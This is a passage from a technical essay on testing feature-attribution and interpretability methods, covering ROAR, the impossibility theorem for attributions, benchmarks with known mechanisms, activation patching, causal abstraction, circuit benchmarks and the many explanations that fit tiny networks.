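Cai and colleagues reproduced the original finding on three small image collections, where plain gradients, a smoothed version of them and integrated gradients all did worse than random under ROAR. They then reversed the procedure, keeping the highest-scoring 10% of pixels and retraining on those, so higher accuracy meant a better attribution. Integrated gradients now came first on all three collections. They take this as support for the new test because theory had led them to expect it. The argument is partly circular, because they judge the test by whether it favours a method they already believed in. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping pixels instead of removing them, and all the methods scored within a narrow range.

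Their proposal to retrain only the last layer, which converts the network's internal features into a decision, is more useful for questions about one model. It keeps much more of the original model than full retraining does and, with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training time, runs about 100 times faster. On ImageNet, integrated gradients did well on ResNet-50 but hardly better than random on a transformer, a network with a different architecture. A smoothed version of integrated gradients did well on both, so how well a method does can depend on the network. The retrained layer can also learn to rely on internal features that the original layer did not use.

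### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Even a correctly computed attribution may not contain the information that an analyst wants from it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, treat this as a problem of statistical testing. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a model's output rises when $x_1$ goes up slightly, and she can see only the attribution. Her sensitivity is the probability that she says "it rises" when it does. Her specificity is the probability that she says "it doesn't" when it doesn't. Someone who ignores the attribution and flips a coin gets one half for each, for a sum of 1. The theorem states that, in the worst case over the models she might face, no rule for reading the attribution does better:

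$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

The theorem has conditions on the method, the models and the baseline:

- The attribution method must be complete, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. It must also be linear, which means roughly that it explains a sum of functions by explaining each one and adding the results. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.
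- The class of possible models must be rich enough to include functions that bend between the baseline and the input. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but linear models do not.
- The baseline must lie at least partly outside the region that the question is about. Otherwise the scores would be tied to the model's behaviour in that region.

An example with one feature and three functions shows why the theorem holds. The baseline is 0 and the input is 1. The first function is the straight line $2x$. The second rises to 2 at $x=0.5$ and then stays flat. The third rises to 3 at $x=0.75$ and then falls by 4 per unit of $x$.

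| Function | Score at $x=1$ | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 1.8 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Climbs, then flat | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Climbs, then falls | 2 | 2.4 | 2 | 1.6 |

Completeness requires the score to be $f(1)-f(0)$, which is 2 for all three functions, so a rule that uses only this score can't distinguish them. If the rule predicts "the output rises" with probability $p$, it is right about the straight line with probability $p$ and right about the falling function with probability $1-p$, and these add up to 1. The argument extends to many features when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. SHAP and integrated gradients then score each feature by the difference between its function's values at the input and at the baseline, so every function could be bent near the input, while keeping those two values, without changing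 any score.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes the theorem as unsurprising because it relies on functions with many linear pieces, which a list of scores cannot capture. The example above suggests that this understates the theorem's importance, since two pieces are enough to make a score misleading. *Sum-of-Parts* also gives an impossibility result for much simpler functions, where a single group of correlated features prevents any satisfactory scoring of each feature. It proposes scoring groups of features instead. In the three-model example, scoring $x_1$ and $x_2$ as one group would give every model a 2, which is correct but hides the difference between the basins.

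Attributions can still work on some models under the theorem. For the linear models A, B and C, dividing each score by the feature's distance from the baseline gives the exact weight, and the weights predict every response. An analyst who knows that her model is nearly linear between the baseline and the input can make similar predictions. The theorem also doesn't rule out methods that are not complete. The gradient, for example, gives the slope at the input, so it can be used to predict the effects of very small changes.

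The simplest way around the theorem is to query the model directly. An analyst who wants to know the model's output at 1.1 can run it at 1.1. To learn about a range, she can run it at many points, and she needs more points if the output can change quickly between them. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that, once someone has specified the task, repeatedly evaluating the model can do better than many complicated attribution methods.

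This matters for basins because the clustering uses only the attribution scores. Models with almost identical attributions may still respond in opposite ways to a small change in the input, so models in a tight cluster don't necessarily behave alike.

### Tests on models with a known mechanism

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by testing attributions on models whose workings they already know. Early attempts did this by controlling the training data. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang (2019) trained pairs of models in which one was known to rely more on certain features than the other, then checked whether attributions reflected the difference. Some popular methods tended to give high scores to unimportant features.

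In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues modified existing datasets so that the correct attribution would be known. For example, one could shuffle the labels on a set of photographs and add a small mark to each photograph that shows its new label. The original content no longer helps predict the label, so a model that predicts new cases well must use the mark, and a good attribution should point to it. Zhou and colleagues tested three kinds of explanation and found deficiencies in them. Such a test can expose a bad method, but passing it is weaker evidence that a method is good, because a planted mark is an unusually clean signal.

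In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) went further and set the weights of small neural networks by hand. Each network performs one simple computation, such as adding weighted inputs or letting one feature cancel another. The researchers compared the scores from seven versions of common attribution methods with the expected scores, then repeated the comparison on networks trained to do the same tasks. On the handmade networks that add weighted inputs, six of the seven matched the expected scores to three decimal places, and the seventh was very close.

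Results from handmade networks on harder tasks did not fully carry over to trained networks. When one feature could cancel another, a sampling estimate of Shapley values was about three times as accurate as integrated gradients on the handmade networks (mean squared error of 0.055 versus 0.175), but the two were about equally accurate on the trained ones (0.068 versus 0.060). Lee and colleagues suspect that cancellation in their handmade design reduces the gradient to zero, whereas a trained network spreads the computation over many units.

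The error on a trained network is also hard to interpret, because the expected scores describe the handmade network. If the trained network solves the task differently, a correct attribution will look wrong. Suppose the expected answer in the three-model example were (2,0) and training had produced model B. The attribution (0,2) would then count as a serious error, although it describes model B correctly.

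The image tests in *XAI-Units* raise a similar question. Lee and colleagues trained networks to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds that gave no clue to the answer. Around 95% of the attribution fell on the shape for a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches, but only about 70% did for a transformer. The scores don't show whether the attributions were worse for the transformer or the transformer really used more of the background.

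In tests on a small language model, the attribution found by removing words depended heavily on how reliably the model behaved. Lee and colleagues trained the model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. In a version that did this very reliably, removing one word at a time placed all of the attribution on the trigger word. In a less reliable version, the same method placed only about 8% there. Integrated gradients placed 4% or less on the trigger word in both versions.

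Lee and colleagues warn that performance on handmade networks may not represent real-world performance. The expected scores also come from replacing inputs with a baseline, usually zero, so a method that defines attribution differently can fail the tests without containing a mistake. The clearest use of these tests is to catch faults. One test exposed an error in a popular software library's version of DeepLIFT, a gradient-based attribution method. The error score averaged 62.9 with the library's default settings and fell to zero after a correction. An analyst could run similar tests before comparing basins, since a software fault could create or hide a difference between them.

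### A cross-prediction test for basins

Deletion tests compare rankings, ROAR replaces the model with a retrained one, and benchmarks with known mechanisms use models built for the purpose. A test for basins should use the actual trained models and check the sizes of the scores. The cross-prediction test proposed here is not taken from a published method, although it closely resembles Yang's comparison of paired models.

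The analyst takes a model from each basin and computes their attributions with the same method and baseline. She then chooses some sets of features, including single features and larger groups, and returns each set to its baseline values. An additive attribution $\phi$ predicts that the output will fall by the sum of the scores in the set. With $S$ for a set, $m$ for the number of sets and $x_{S\to x'}$ for the changed input, the average squared error of attribution $\phi$ on model $f$ is

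$$E(\phi,f)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{S}\Big[f(x)-f(x_{S\to x'})-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big]^2$$

She computes this error for every attribution on every model. If the basins reflect real differences in behaviour, each attribution should predict its own model better than the rival attributions do.

In the three-model example, we can change the input (1,1) in three ways: set $x_1$, $x_2$ or both to zero. These changes lower model A's output by 2, 0 and 2, model B's by 0, 2 and 2, and model C's by 1, 1 and 2. The table gives the errors.

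| Attribution | Error on model A | Error on model B | Error on model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's, (2, 0) | 0 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| B's, (0, 2) | 2.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| C's, (1, 1) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |

Only the changes to single features produce errors. When both features are set to zero, every attribution correctly predicts that the output falls by 2. The informative changes are therefore those that break the correlation in the data. A test that separates A from B has to use such inputs, even though critics of deletion tests object to them, because the two models agree everywhere else. With neural networks, the analyst can reduce the risk from these inputs by making small changes as well as large ones and by repeating the test with several replacement values, since a result that appears with only one replacement is weak evidence.

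Changing larger groups of features becomes important when features interact. The model $x_1x_2$ has the attribution (½, ½) at (1,1), which predicts that the output will fall by ½ when either feature is set to zero, but it falls by 1. Cai and colleagues give a more extreme case, $(x_1-x_2)^2$. At (1,1), integrated gradients and Shapley values both give each feature a score of zero, yet setting either feature to zero changes the output from 0 to 1. An attribution can therefore predict better than the alternatives and still predict badly, so the analyst should report the size of its error as well as the comparison.

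The zeros in the table are also weak evidence, because the analyst computed the attributions from the same outputs that she then predicted. A harder test would involve values left out of that calculation. For example, if she moves $x_1$ halfway to the baseline, A's attribution implies that the output falls by 1, which is right for model A and wrong for model B. The impossibility theorem shows that such predictions can fail when a model is nonlinear between the baseline and the input, so they are worth testing.

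She should also try attributions from other models in the same basin. Suppose a clustering program splits the line of gradient-descent models from the earlier example at the point where the two weights are equal. A model with weights (1.05, 0.95) would then be in model A's cluster, and one with weights (0.95, 1.05) would be in the other. At the input (1,1), each model's attribution equals its weights. Model A's attribution predicts the first model with an error of about 0.60, while the attribution from the other cluster has an error of only 0.007. When an attribution from another cluster predicts a model much better than one from its own cluster does, the boundary between the clusters is probably artificial.

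Other results would suggest a problem with the attributions. If A's attribution predicted both models better than B's did, B's was most likely computed inaccurately, for example with too few samples in a SHAP estimate. If both attributions predicted both models equally well, the basins would not correspond to any difference in behaviour under the changes tested.

When each attribution outperforms the others on its own model, as in the table, the analyst has good evidence that the basins describe real differences between models, but she still has no reason to prefer one basin as a description of how the outcome is actually produced. If the outcome in the example had been $2x_2$ plus noise instead of $2x_1$ plus noise, the training data would have looked the same, and the pipeline could have returned the same three models, with the same numbers in the table.

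## What can be learned by intervening inside the model?

When two networks compute the same function by different steps, neither input tests nor exact attributions can distinguish them, because both depend only on how the output varies with the input. An analyst with access to a network can instead read its intermediate values, overwrite one and let the rest of the computation continue.

### Activation patching step by step

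The two networks mentioned earlier, which compute $2x_1$ in different ways, are a small example. Each has two hidden units, which are numbers it computes between the input and the output.

- **Direct network:** $h_1=2x_1$, $h_2=2x_2$, and the output is $h_1$.
- **Sum-and-difference network:** $h_1=x_1+x_2$, $h_2=x_1-x_2$, and the output is $h_1+h_2$.

Both return $2x_1$ for every input, and both have the attribution (2,0) at the input (1,1) with a baseline of zero.

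Activation patching means replacing an internal value during one run with its value from another run. To patch $h_1$ in the sum-and-difference network, the analyst takes three steps:

1. She runs the network on (1,1) and records $h_1=2$, $h_2=0$ and an output of 2.
2. She runs it on (0,1) and records $h_1=1$, $h_2=-1$ and an output of 0.
3. She runs it on (1,1) again, but overwrites $h_1$ with 1 before the network computes its output. Since $h_2$ is still 0, the output is 1.

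The patch lowers the output by 1, half the difference between the two original runs. The table lists the output at (1,1) after each possible patch of one unit.

| Input that supplies the new value | Unit patched | Direct network | Sum-and-difference network |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,1) | $h_1$ | 0 | 1 |
| (0,1) | $h_2$ | 2 | 1 |
| (1,0) | $h_1$ | 2 | 1 |
| (1,0) | $h_2$ | 2 | 3 |

Changing $x_1$ affects the output only through $h_1$ in the direct network, but through both $h_1$ and $h_2$ in the sum-and-difference network. In the last two rows, changing $x_2$ from 1 to 0 does not affect the output of either network, but the patches show that the sum-and-difference network does process $x_2$. The change lowers $h_1$ by 1 and raises $h_2$ by 1, and the two effects cancel. The attribution (2,0) is correct for both networks but does not show this difference between them.

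An analyst can patch in either direction. Noising starts from the run that shows the behaviour and inserts values from the run that doesn't. Denoising does the reverse. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), noising finds which parts are necessary for a behaviour, and denoising finds which are sufficient.

Noising and denoising can give opposite results. Suppose two units both equal $2x_1$, and the output is the larger of the two. Noising one unit changes nothing, because the other still holds the original value, while denoising one unit restores the full output. If the output is instead the smaller of the two, noising one unit removes the behaviour, but denoising one unit does not restore it. An analyst who tries only one direction could miss both units.

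### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Patching can show that a unit matters without showing what information it carries. To test a claim about what information it carries, a researcher writes down a simple algorithm the network might be following and checks whether the two respond alike to matching interventions. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) developed a general theory of this comparison. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if each of its variables corresponds to some part of the network and matching interventions on both always have matching effects.

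The usual test is an interchange intervention, which uses two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the algorithm on the base but sets one variable to the value it would have for the source. She then does the same to the corresponding part of the network and compares the outputs.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that study model internals, illustrates this with addition. Suppose a researcher claims that a language model adds two-digit numbers by carrying a one when the last digits add up to ten or more. With 17+25 as the base, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. With 30+47 as the source, the carry is 0. Running this algorithm on 17+25 with the carry from 30+47 gives 32. If the language model also outputs 32 when she patches the part that supposedly holds the carry, the result supports her claim.

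Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the two outputs agree. With $\mathcal{L}$ for the network, $\mathcal{H}$ for the algorithm, $i$ for an intervention on the network and $\omega(i)$ for the matching one on the algorithm, it is

$$\text{IIA}=\mathbb{E}_{i}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[\tau(\mathcal{L}_i)=\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big]\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ and $\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$ are the outputs after the interventions, and $\tau$ translates the network's output into the algorithm's terms. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the outputs agree and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the interventions the researcher samples. Geiger and colleagues point out that if every base input is also used as its own source, the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy and gives no information about the inside of the network.

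Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand to follow a known algorithm. The network sees two pairs of shapes and should answer yes if both pairs match or both differ. The algorithm first checks each pair, then compares the two results. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of base and source for each intermediate result and 531,441 for both together. The network agreed with the algorithm on all of them. When they trained a network on the same task, they could not tell from its weights whether it used the algorithm. They had to search for suitable directions in its internal space, which are weighted combinations of units, using a method called distributed alignment search.

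The two networks for $2x_1$ show why both the inputs and the choice of parts matter. We can test each network against an algorithm that computes one intermediate variable, $M=2x_1$, and returns it as the output, with $M$ matched to $h_1$. Using all four combinations of 0 and 1 as base and source gives 16 tests. The direct network passes all of them, while the sum-and-difference network passes six, for an accuracy of 37.5%. If we use only the inputs that occur in the data, (0,0) and (1,1), the sum-and-difference network also passes every test, because $h_2$ is then always 0 and $h_1$ always equals $2x_1$.

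It also passes all 16 tests if we match $M$ to the direction $h_1+h_2$ instead of a single unit. The two networks therefore compute differently if we treat units as their parts, but not if we treat directions as their parts. Researchers have had similar disagreements about small networks trained on the rules of mathematical groups.

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis by making changes that should not affect the model's behaviour if the hypothesis is true. If a researcher claims that a unit carries only the value of $x_1$, she can replace the unit's value with its value on any other input that has the same $x_1$. She makes all the replacements that her hypothesis permits and measures how much of the behaviour remains. For the sum-and-difference network, the claim that $h_1$ carries only $x_1$ fails when she swaps its values between (1,1)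 and (1,0), which have the same $x_1$. A vague hypothesis is harder to refute because it permits fewer replacements. For example, the claim that every detail of the input matters permits none, so it always passes.

### Do SHAP scores predict the effects of internal features?

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. To separate them, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the values in one layer as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, hoping that each feature has one meaning. They can then give each feature an attribution score, as they would for an input.

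In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether such scores predict the effect of changing the features. They used GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features. The texts were one-sentence film reviews labelled positive or negative. The researchers trained two probes, small models that predict the label from the features. The linear probe was right 76.1% of the time, and the other, a small neural network, 73.5%. They then used SHAP to score how much each feature contributed to the probes' predictions.

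The causal tests covered 116 features that had a non-zero weight in the linear probe and were active in at least 5% of the validation reviews. Each test either ablated a feature, by setting it to zero, or steered it, by adding a fixed amount scaled to its usual size, and then measured the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. One rank correlation, which ignores signs, shows whether features with larger scores have larger effects. Another shows whether the sign of the score predicts the direction of the effect.

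The first runs were inconclusive because they used only 20 randomly chosen features, and with so few, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be distinguishable from zero. SHAP's correlation with the size of the steering effect was −0.08 for the linear probe and −0.30 for the neural one. When Xie and Al-Moubayed drew ten different sets of 20 features, the average for the linear probe was 0.26, and the original draw was the weakest of the ten. None of the 150 correlations from these draws was significant after correcting for the number of tests.

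The full-size runs used all 116 features. The table gives the correlations for steering at the last position in the sentence, where the probes also read the features. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correction.

| Score | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| SHAP, neural probe | 0.28* | −0.16 |
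| Integrated gradients, neural probe | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Gradient times input, neural probe | 0.20 | −0.03 |

A correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the ranks. With the features steered at every position instead, SHAP's correlation with the size of the effect fell to 0.24 for the linear probe (still significant) and 0.21 for the neural probe (not significant).

These numbers don't show that SHAP misdescribed the probes. SHAP's calculation is exact for a linear probe, but Xie and Al-Moubayed intervened on GPT-2 and deliberately measured its behaviour, not the probe's. A feature can help a probe recognise a positive review even if GPT-2 makes little use of it when choosing the next word.

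The failure to predict direction probably has a simpler cause. With $w_j$ for the probe's weight on feature $j$, the average SHAP score is

$$\Phi_j=w_j(\bar{x}_j-\mu_j)$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's average over the reviews being explained and $\mu_j$ its average over 100 background reviews. Both sets come from the same collection, so the bracket is close to zero, and its sign depends largely on which reviews happened to be in the background. The weights themselves, which don't have this problem, predicted direction best.

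Scores for individual reviews avoid some of this averaging. Among the features active in a review, they predicted the direction of the effect better than the averages did (for the linear probe, 0.14 against −0.31), but they predicted its size no better.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment came from. They either deleted a review's only emotional word or added a short clause containing one, then checked whether SHAP ranked the features that changed above those that did not. It did 79% of the time for additions but 52% for deletions, which is close to chance. They suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, so none stands out.

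They conclude that agreement between attribution methods cannot replace a causal test. For the neural probe, the rankings by SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, far more strongly than with the measured effects. Although the study covers one model, one layer and one task, this conclusion also matters for basins. If several methods produce the same groups, that agreement is not evidence that the scores are causally correct.

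### How a patch can mislead

A patched value may lie outside the range the network normally produces. In the running example, $x_1$ always equals $x_2$ in the data, so $h_2$ in the sum-and-difference network is always 0. A patch from the input (0,1) sets it to −1. In a larger network, such a value could activate parts that play no role in ordinary cases. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that patched values often leave the normal range, across many methods, and can activate hidden circuits whose activity seems to confirm the hypothesis. Some published experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15.

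One common reply is to take every patched value from a real input, so that each part only takes values that occur in practice. Mueller and colleagues do this in their benchmark. It keeps each value realistic, but not necessarily the combination of values. In the direct network, inserting $h_1$ from (0,0) into a run on (1,1) sets the two units to 0 and 2, although they are equal in every ordinary case.

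*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* also proposes a training penalty that keeps patched values closer to normal ones. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) objects that the penalty reduces departures from normal values overall without targeting the harmful ones, and tests detectors on cases where the harmful patches are known. It also cites a finding by Vaidyanathan and colleagues that the effect of a patch includes interactions between parts, which grow with the distance between the original and patched values. Smaller patches are therefore easier to interpret. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, measures this distance and treats setting a part to zero as outside the normal range by construction.

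Networks can also compensate for a removed part. In 2023, Tom McGrath and colleagues found that when they removed one attention layer from a language model, another layer compensated. They called this the Hydra effect. For example, suppose $h_1=2x_1$, a backup unit computes $b=2x_1-h_1$, and the output is $h_1+b$. In a normal run, the backup is 0 and $h_1$ produces the entire output. If an analyst sets $h_1$ to 0, the backup rises to $2x_1$ and the output stays the same, so she could wrongly conclude that $h_1$ normally contributes nothing.

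She can detect this by holding the backup at its original value while she removes $h_1$. The output then falls to 0. Together, the two experiments show that the network normally uses $h_1$ to produce its output but can produce it without $h_1$. Ordinary redundancy, where two parts carry the same information all the time, causes a similar problem. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) notes that inserting values from a corrupted run into a clean one tends to miss important neurons when the network is redundant. Either denoising or removing several parts at once can reveal them.

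Patches along directions have a further weakness, which Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described in 2023. Such a patch can change the output by activating a pathway that is dormant in normal use. Consider a network with three units and an input $x$ that is 0 or 1. The first unit equals $x$, but the output ignores it. The second is 0 for every input. The third equals $x$, and the output is $h_3+2h_2$, so in normal use the output depends on $x$ only through $h_3$. Suppose a researcher patches the direction that weights $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally, with $x=0$ as the base and $x=1$ as the source. In the source run, the component along that direction is ½ in each of the two units. The patch therefore sets $h_1$ and $h_2$ to ½, and the output rises from 0 to 1, exactly as in the source run. The patch seems to have found where the network stores $x$, but it changed the output through $h_2$, which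 is always 0 when the network runs unpatched.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that even sensible explanations can count as illusions under this definition, and that the illusions Makelov and colleagues found in practice resulted from how they trained and evaluated their patches. The sum-and-difference network supports part of the reply. The direction $h_1+h_2$ carries $2x_1$ for every input, but $h_2$ is always 0 on the training data, so a patch along that direction works partly by activating a dormant unit. Whether this counts as an illusion depends on which inputs the explanation is meant to cover. Either way, the researcher can patch the units separately and check which ones vary in ordinary runs. In the three-unit example, these checks would show that $h_1$ has no effect and $h_2$ never varies.

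### Which methods find the right parts?

Mueller and colleagues built their benchmark because researchers had been testing each new method on different tasks with different measures. One half of it concerns circuits, which are subsets of a network's components that supposedly carry out a given behaviour. To test a circuit, the benchmark patches everything outside it with values from an input that has a different answer. Let $m$ be the model's preference for the right answer over that other answer. The faithfulness of circuit $C$ in network $N$ is

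$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ means that every component has been patched. A value of 1 means that the circuit has the same preference as the full network. Each method supplies circuits $C_k$ of many sizes, with $k$ for the fraction of connections kept, and receives two scores:

$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

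A high CPR is the goal when looking for components that help performance, whereas a low CMD is the goal when trying to reproduce what the network does. These goals conflict when a circuit leaves out components that favour the wrong answer. If the circuit then favours the right answer one and a half times as strongly as the full network does, the excess improves its CPR but worsens its CMD.

The method that did best on average uses integrated gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection. Measuring each effect exactly did not always work better. In a task about completing a sentence with the right person's name, exact patching had a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 Small but 0.49 on another small model, Qwen-2.5, where the gradient method scored 0.02. Mueller and colleagues also trained a network to contain a known circuit, and in that network exact patching ranked a true connection above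 a false one only 28% of the time, compared with 44% for random scores and 81% for the best method. They suggest two reasons for this. Exact patching is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and patching connections one at a time may not predict the effect of patching several together.

The other half of the benchmark uses interchange interventions to locate variables. Distributed alignment search did best, as expected, since it is the only method tested that uses the proposed algorithm to construct its features. Sparse-autoencoder features were no better than ordinary units. In multiple-choice questions, distributed alignment search located a variable for the position of the correct answer with 91% to 100% accuracy in the best layer, depending on the model. The carry in two-digit addition was much harder to find, with a best accuracy of 65% in Llama-3.1 and 44% in Gemma-2. Mueller and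 colleagues consider the Gemma-2 results no better than chance. These models may not use a carry, or may represent it in a form that the methods cannot find.

Later in 2025, the benchmark was used for an open competition. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that teams improved circuit scores by combining several methods and by discarding connections whose effect changed sign between samples. No method scored best on both measures. A combination of methods raised CPR on the name task in GPT-2 Small from 1.85 to 2.43, while its CMD of 0.03 equalled that of the earlier gradient method. A CPR of 2.43 implies a CMD of at least 1.43, so the two scores must come from circuits selected separately for each measure.

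Adding a non-linear step to distributed alignment search raised its average accuracy in locating the variable for a city's continent in Llama-3.1 from 75% to 84%, but did not help it locate the carry in addition. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible search may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. Several different algorithms can also pass the same interchange tests perfectly.

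Results from 2026 are similarly mixed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that its attribution method had the best CMD on three of five tasks with Llama 3.1 and the second best on the other two. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) introduces a different approach that does about as well as the gradient methods. In October, *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compared its method with Matryoshka Attribution, also new, and found that most of Matryoshka's lead in CPR on the benchmark came from circuits with a stronger preference than the full network's. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports several measures separately because a circuit that reproduces the behaviour well may still do badly on other tests. An analyst who wants to understand how a model works rather than improve it should give more weight to CMD.

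### Comparing two basins from the inside

If two models have different exact attributions, their outputs must differ for some inputs. An internal test can help to show whether that difference involves the parts that process real cases. In the running example, the units of the sum-and-difference network can produce all three models:

$$\text{output}=h_1+k\,h_2$$

This is model A when $k=1$, model B when $k=-1$, and model C when $k=0$. In the data, $h_2$ is always 0, so all three models compute their output from $h_1$ in the same way. Their attributions differ only because setting one feature to the baseline makes $h_2$ non-zero.

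This example suggests a simple check, which is to hold every unit that never varies on real cases at its usual value and recompute the attributions. This is not yet an established method.

| How the model is built | Model | Original attribution | Attribution with silent units held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum and difference | A | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Sum and difference | B | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Direct | A | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
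| Direct | B | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |

If the basins merge, as in the first two rows, the models process real cases alike and differ only in their responses to artificial inputs. If the basins remain separate, as in the last two rows, the models use different features. This matters to a hospital, for example, if one of two measurements might later become unreliable. Two direct models that use different features would respond differently to the fault, even though they had always agreed before. Merged basins do not guarantee equal behaviour once conditions change either, because the fault would make $h_2$ non-zero and the sum-and-difference models would also respond differently.

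The result again depends on whether units or directions count as parts. The direct network has no silent unit, but it has a silent direction, $h_1-h_2$, which is 0 whenever the features are equal. Holding that direction at 0 would merge its basins too. The analyst should therefore decide before the test which kind of part to hold fixed, and report both results if she has no reason to prefer one.

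Models in the same basin may also differ internally. The direct and sum-and-difference versions of model A have the same attribution and the same output for every input, yet patching $h_1$ affects them differently. A circuit found in one model is therefore weak evidence about the others in its basin, and an analyst who wants to describe the whole basin needs to repeat the internal test on several of its models.

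## Can several different mechanisms pass every causal test?

An internal test helps to choose between basins only if wrong accounts of a network fail it. The sum-and-difference network passed or failed the same interchange test depending on whether we treated directions or single units as its parts. In networks small enough to search almost completely, researchers have found thousands of accounts that meet the usual criteria. If the rule for matching an algorithm to a network is flexible enough, nearly any algorithm passes. Some of these accounts are real rivals, but others are the same account in different words.

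### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained small networks on logic tasks such as XOR, where the output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, like the lamp with two switches. The networks had two hidden layers of two to five neurons each. An explanation had to state an algorithm made of logic gates and say where in the network each gate sits. The researchers searched for explanations in two ways, both of which people also use on larger networks:

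- **Circuit first.** They ran each possible circuit on its own and kept those that made no errors. They then labelled every neuron in a circuit with a logic gate. A set of labels passed if it was consistent, which means that each neuron's value always matched what its gate should return, given the labels of the neurons feeding into it.
- **Algorithm first.** They wrote down a formula for the task and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate results. A match passed if its interchange accuracy was 100% for every intermediate result.

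Both searches found many explanations. In the table, a mapping is one way of assigning a formula's intermediate results to neurons.

| Network | Circuit first | Algorithm first |
|---|---|---|
| XOR, three neurons per hidden layer | 85 circuits with 45,543 labellings | 159 mappings for the two formulas tested |
| Another XOR network of the same size | 59 circuits with 114,230 labellings | 12 mappings for 4 of 56 formulas |
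| Median network, two neurons per hidden layer | 38 labellings | 8 mappings |
| Median network, five neurons per hidden layer | 910,000 labellings | 3,700 mappings |

No network had exactly one labelling, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. The medians leave out networks for which the search found nothing. For the medians, the researchers searched only circuits that omit more than 30% of the network's components, so a full search would find more labellings.

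Better training did not solve the problem. Training to a much lower error slightly reduced the number of formulas that matched. Training a network on several logic tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four tasks. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and searched its last few layers, which had three neurons each. They found 3,209 circuits there that reproduced the output perfectly. These results don't prove that a large language model has as many explanations, but they give no reason to expect that size alone would remove them.

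### What the counts contain

The second XOR network in the table, which Méloux and colleagues describe in detail, shows how different these explanations are. Its first hidden layer has three neurons, $n_1$, $n_2$ and $n_3$. One of its perfect circuits uses only $n_1$ and $n_2$ from that layer and has 24 consistent labellings. The thresholds in those labellings imply that $n_1$ has three levels, depending on how many inputs are 1.

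| Inputs equal to 1 | Value of $n_1$ | "Not both" | "Neither" | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Above 0.321 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One | Between −0.003 and 0.321 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | Below −0.003 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A logic gate has only two values, so a label must split the three levels into two groups. Cutting at −0.003 makes $n_1$ the gate "not both", while cutting at 0.321 makes it "neither". The same two labels are possible for $n_2$. In twelve of the 24 labellings, $n_1$ is "not both" and $n_2$ is "neither", and in the other twelve they are swapped.

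A single patch would separate these groups. Suppose we run the circuit on (0,0) and replace $n_1$ with its value from (1,0). If $n_1$ is "not both", its label is 1 for both inputs, so the output should stay at 0. If $n_1$ is "neither", its label changes from 1 to 0 while $n_2$, which is "not both", stays at 1, so the output should become 1. Either result would rule out twelve labellings. All the labellings passed because the consistency criterion checks labels only in ordinary runs.

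Some labellings that remain would differ only when "neither" is true and "not both" is false, which never happens in an ordinary run. Others give different labels to a neuron that, under both labellings, has no effect on the output. The enormous circuit-first counts therefore include many explanations that further patches could reject, and many that hardly differ from each other.

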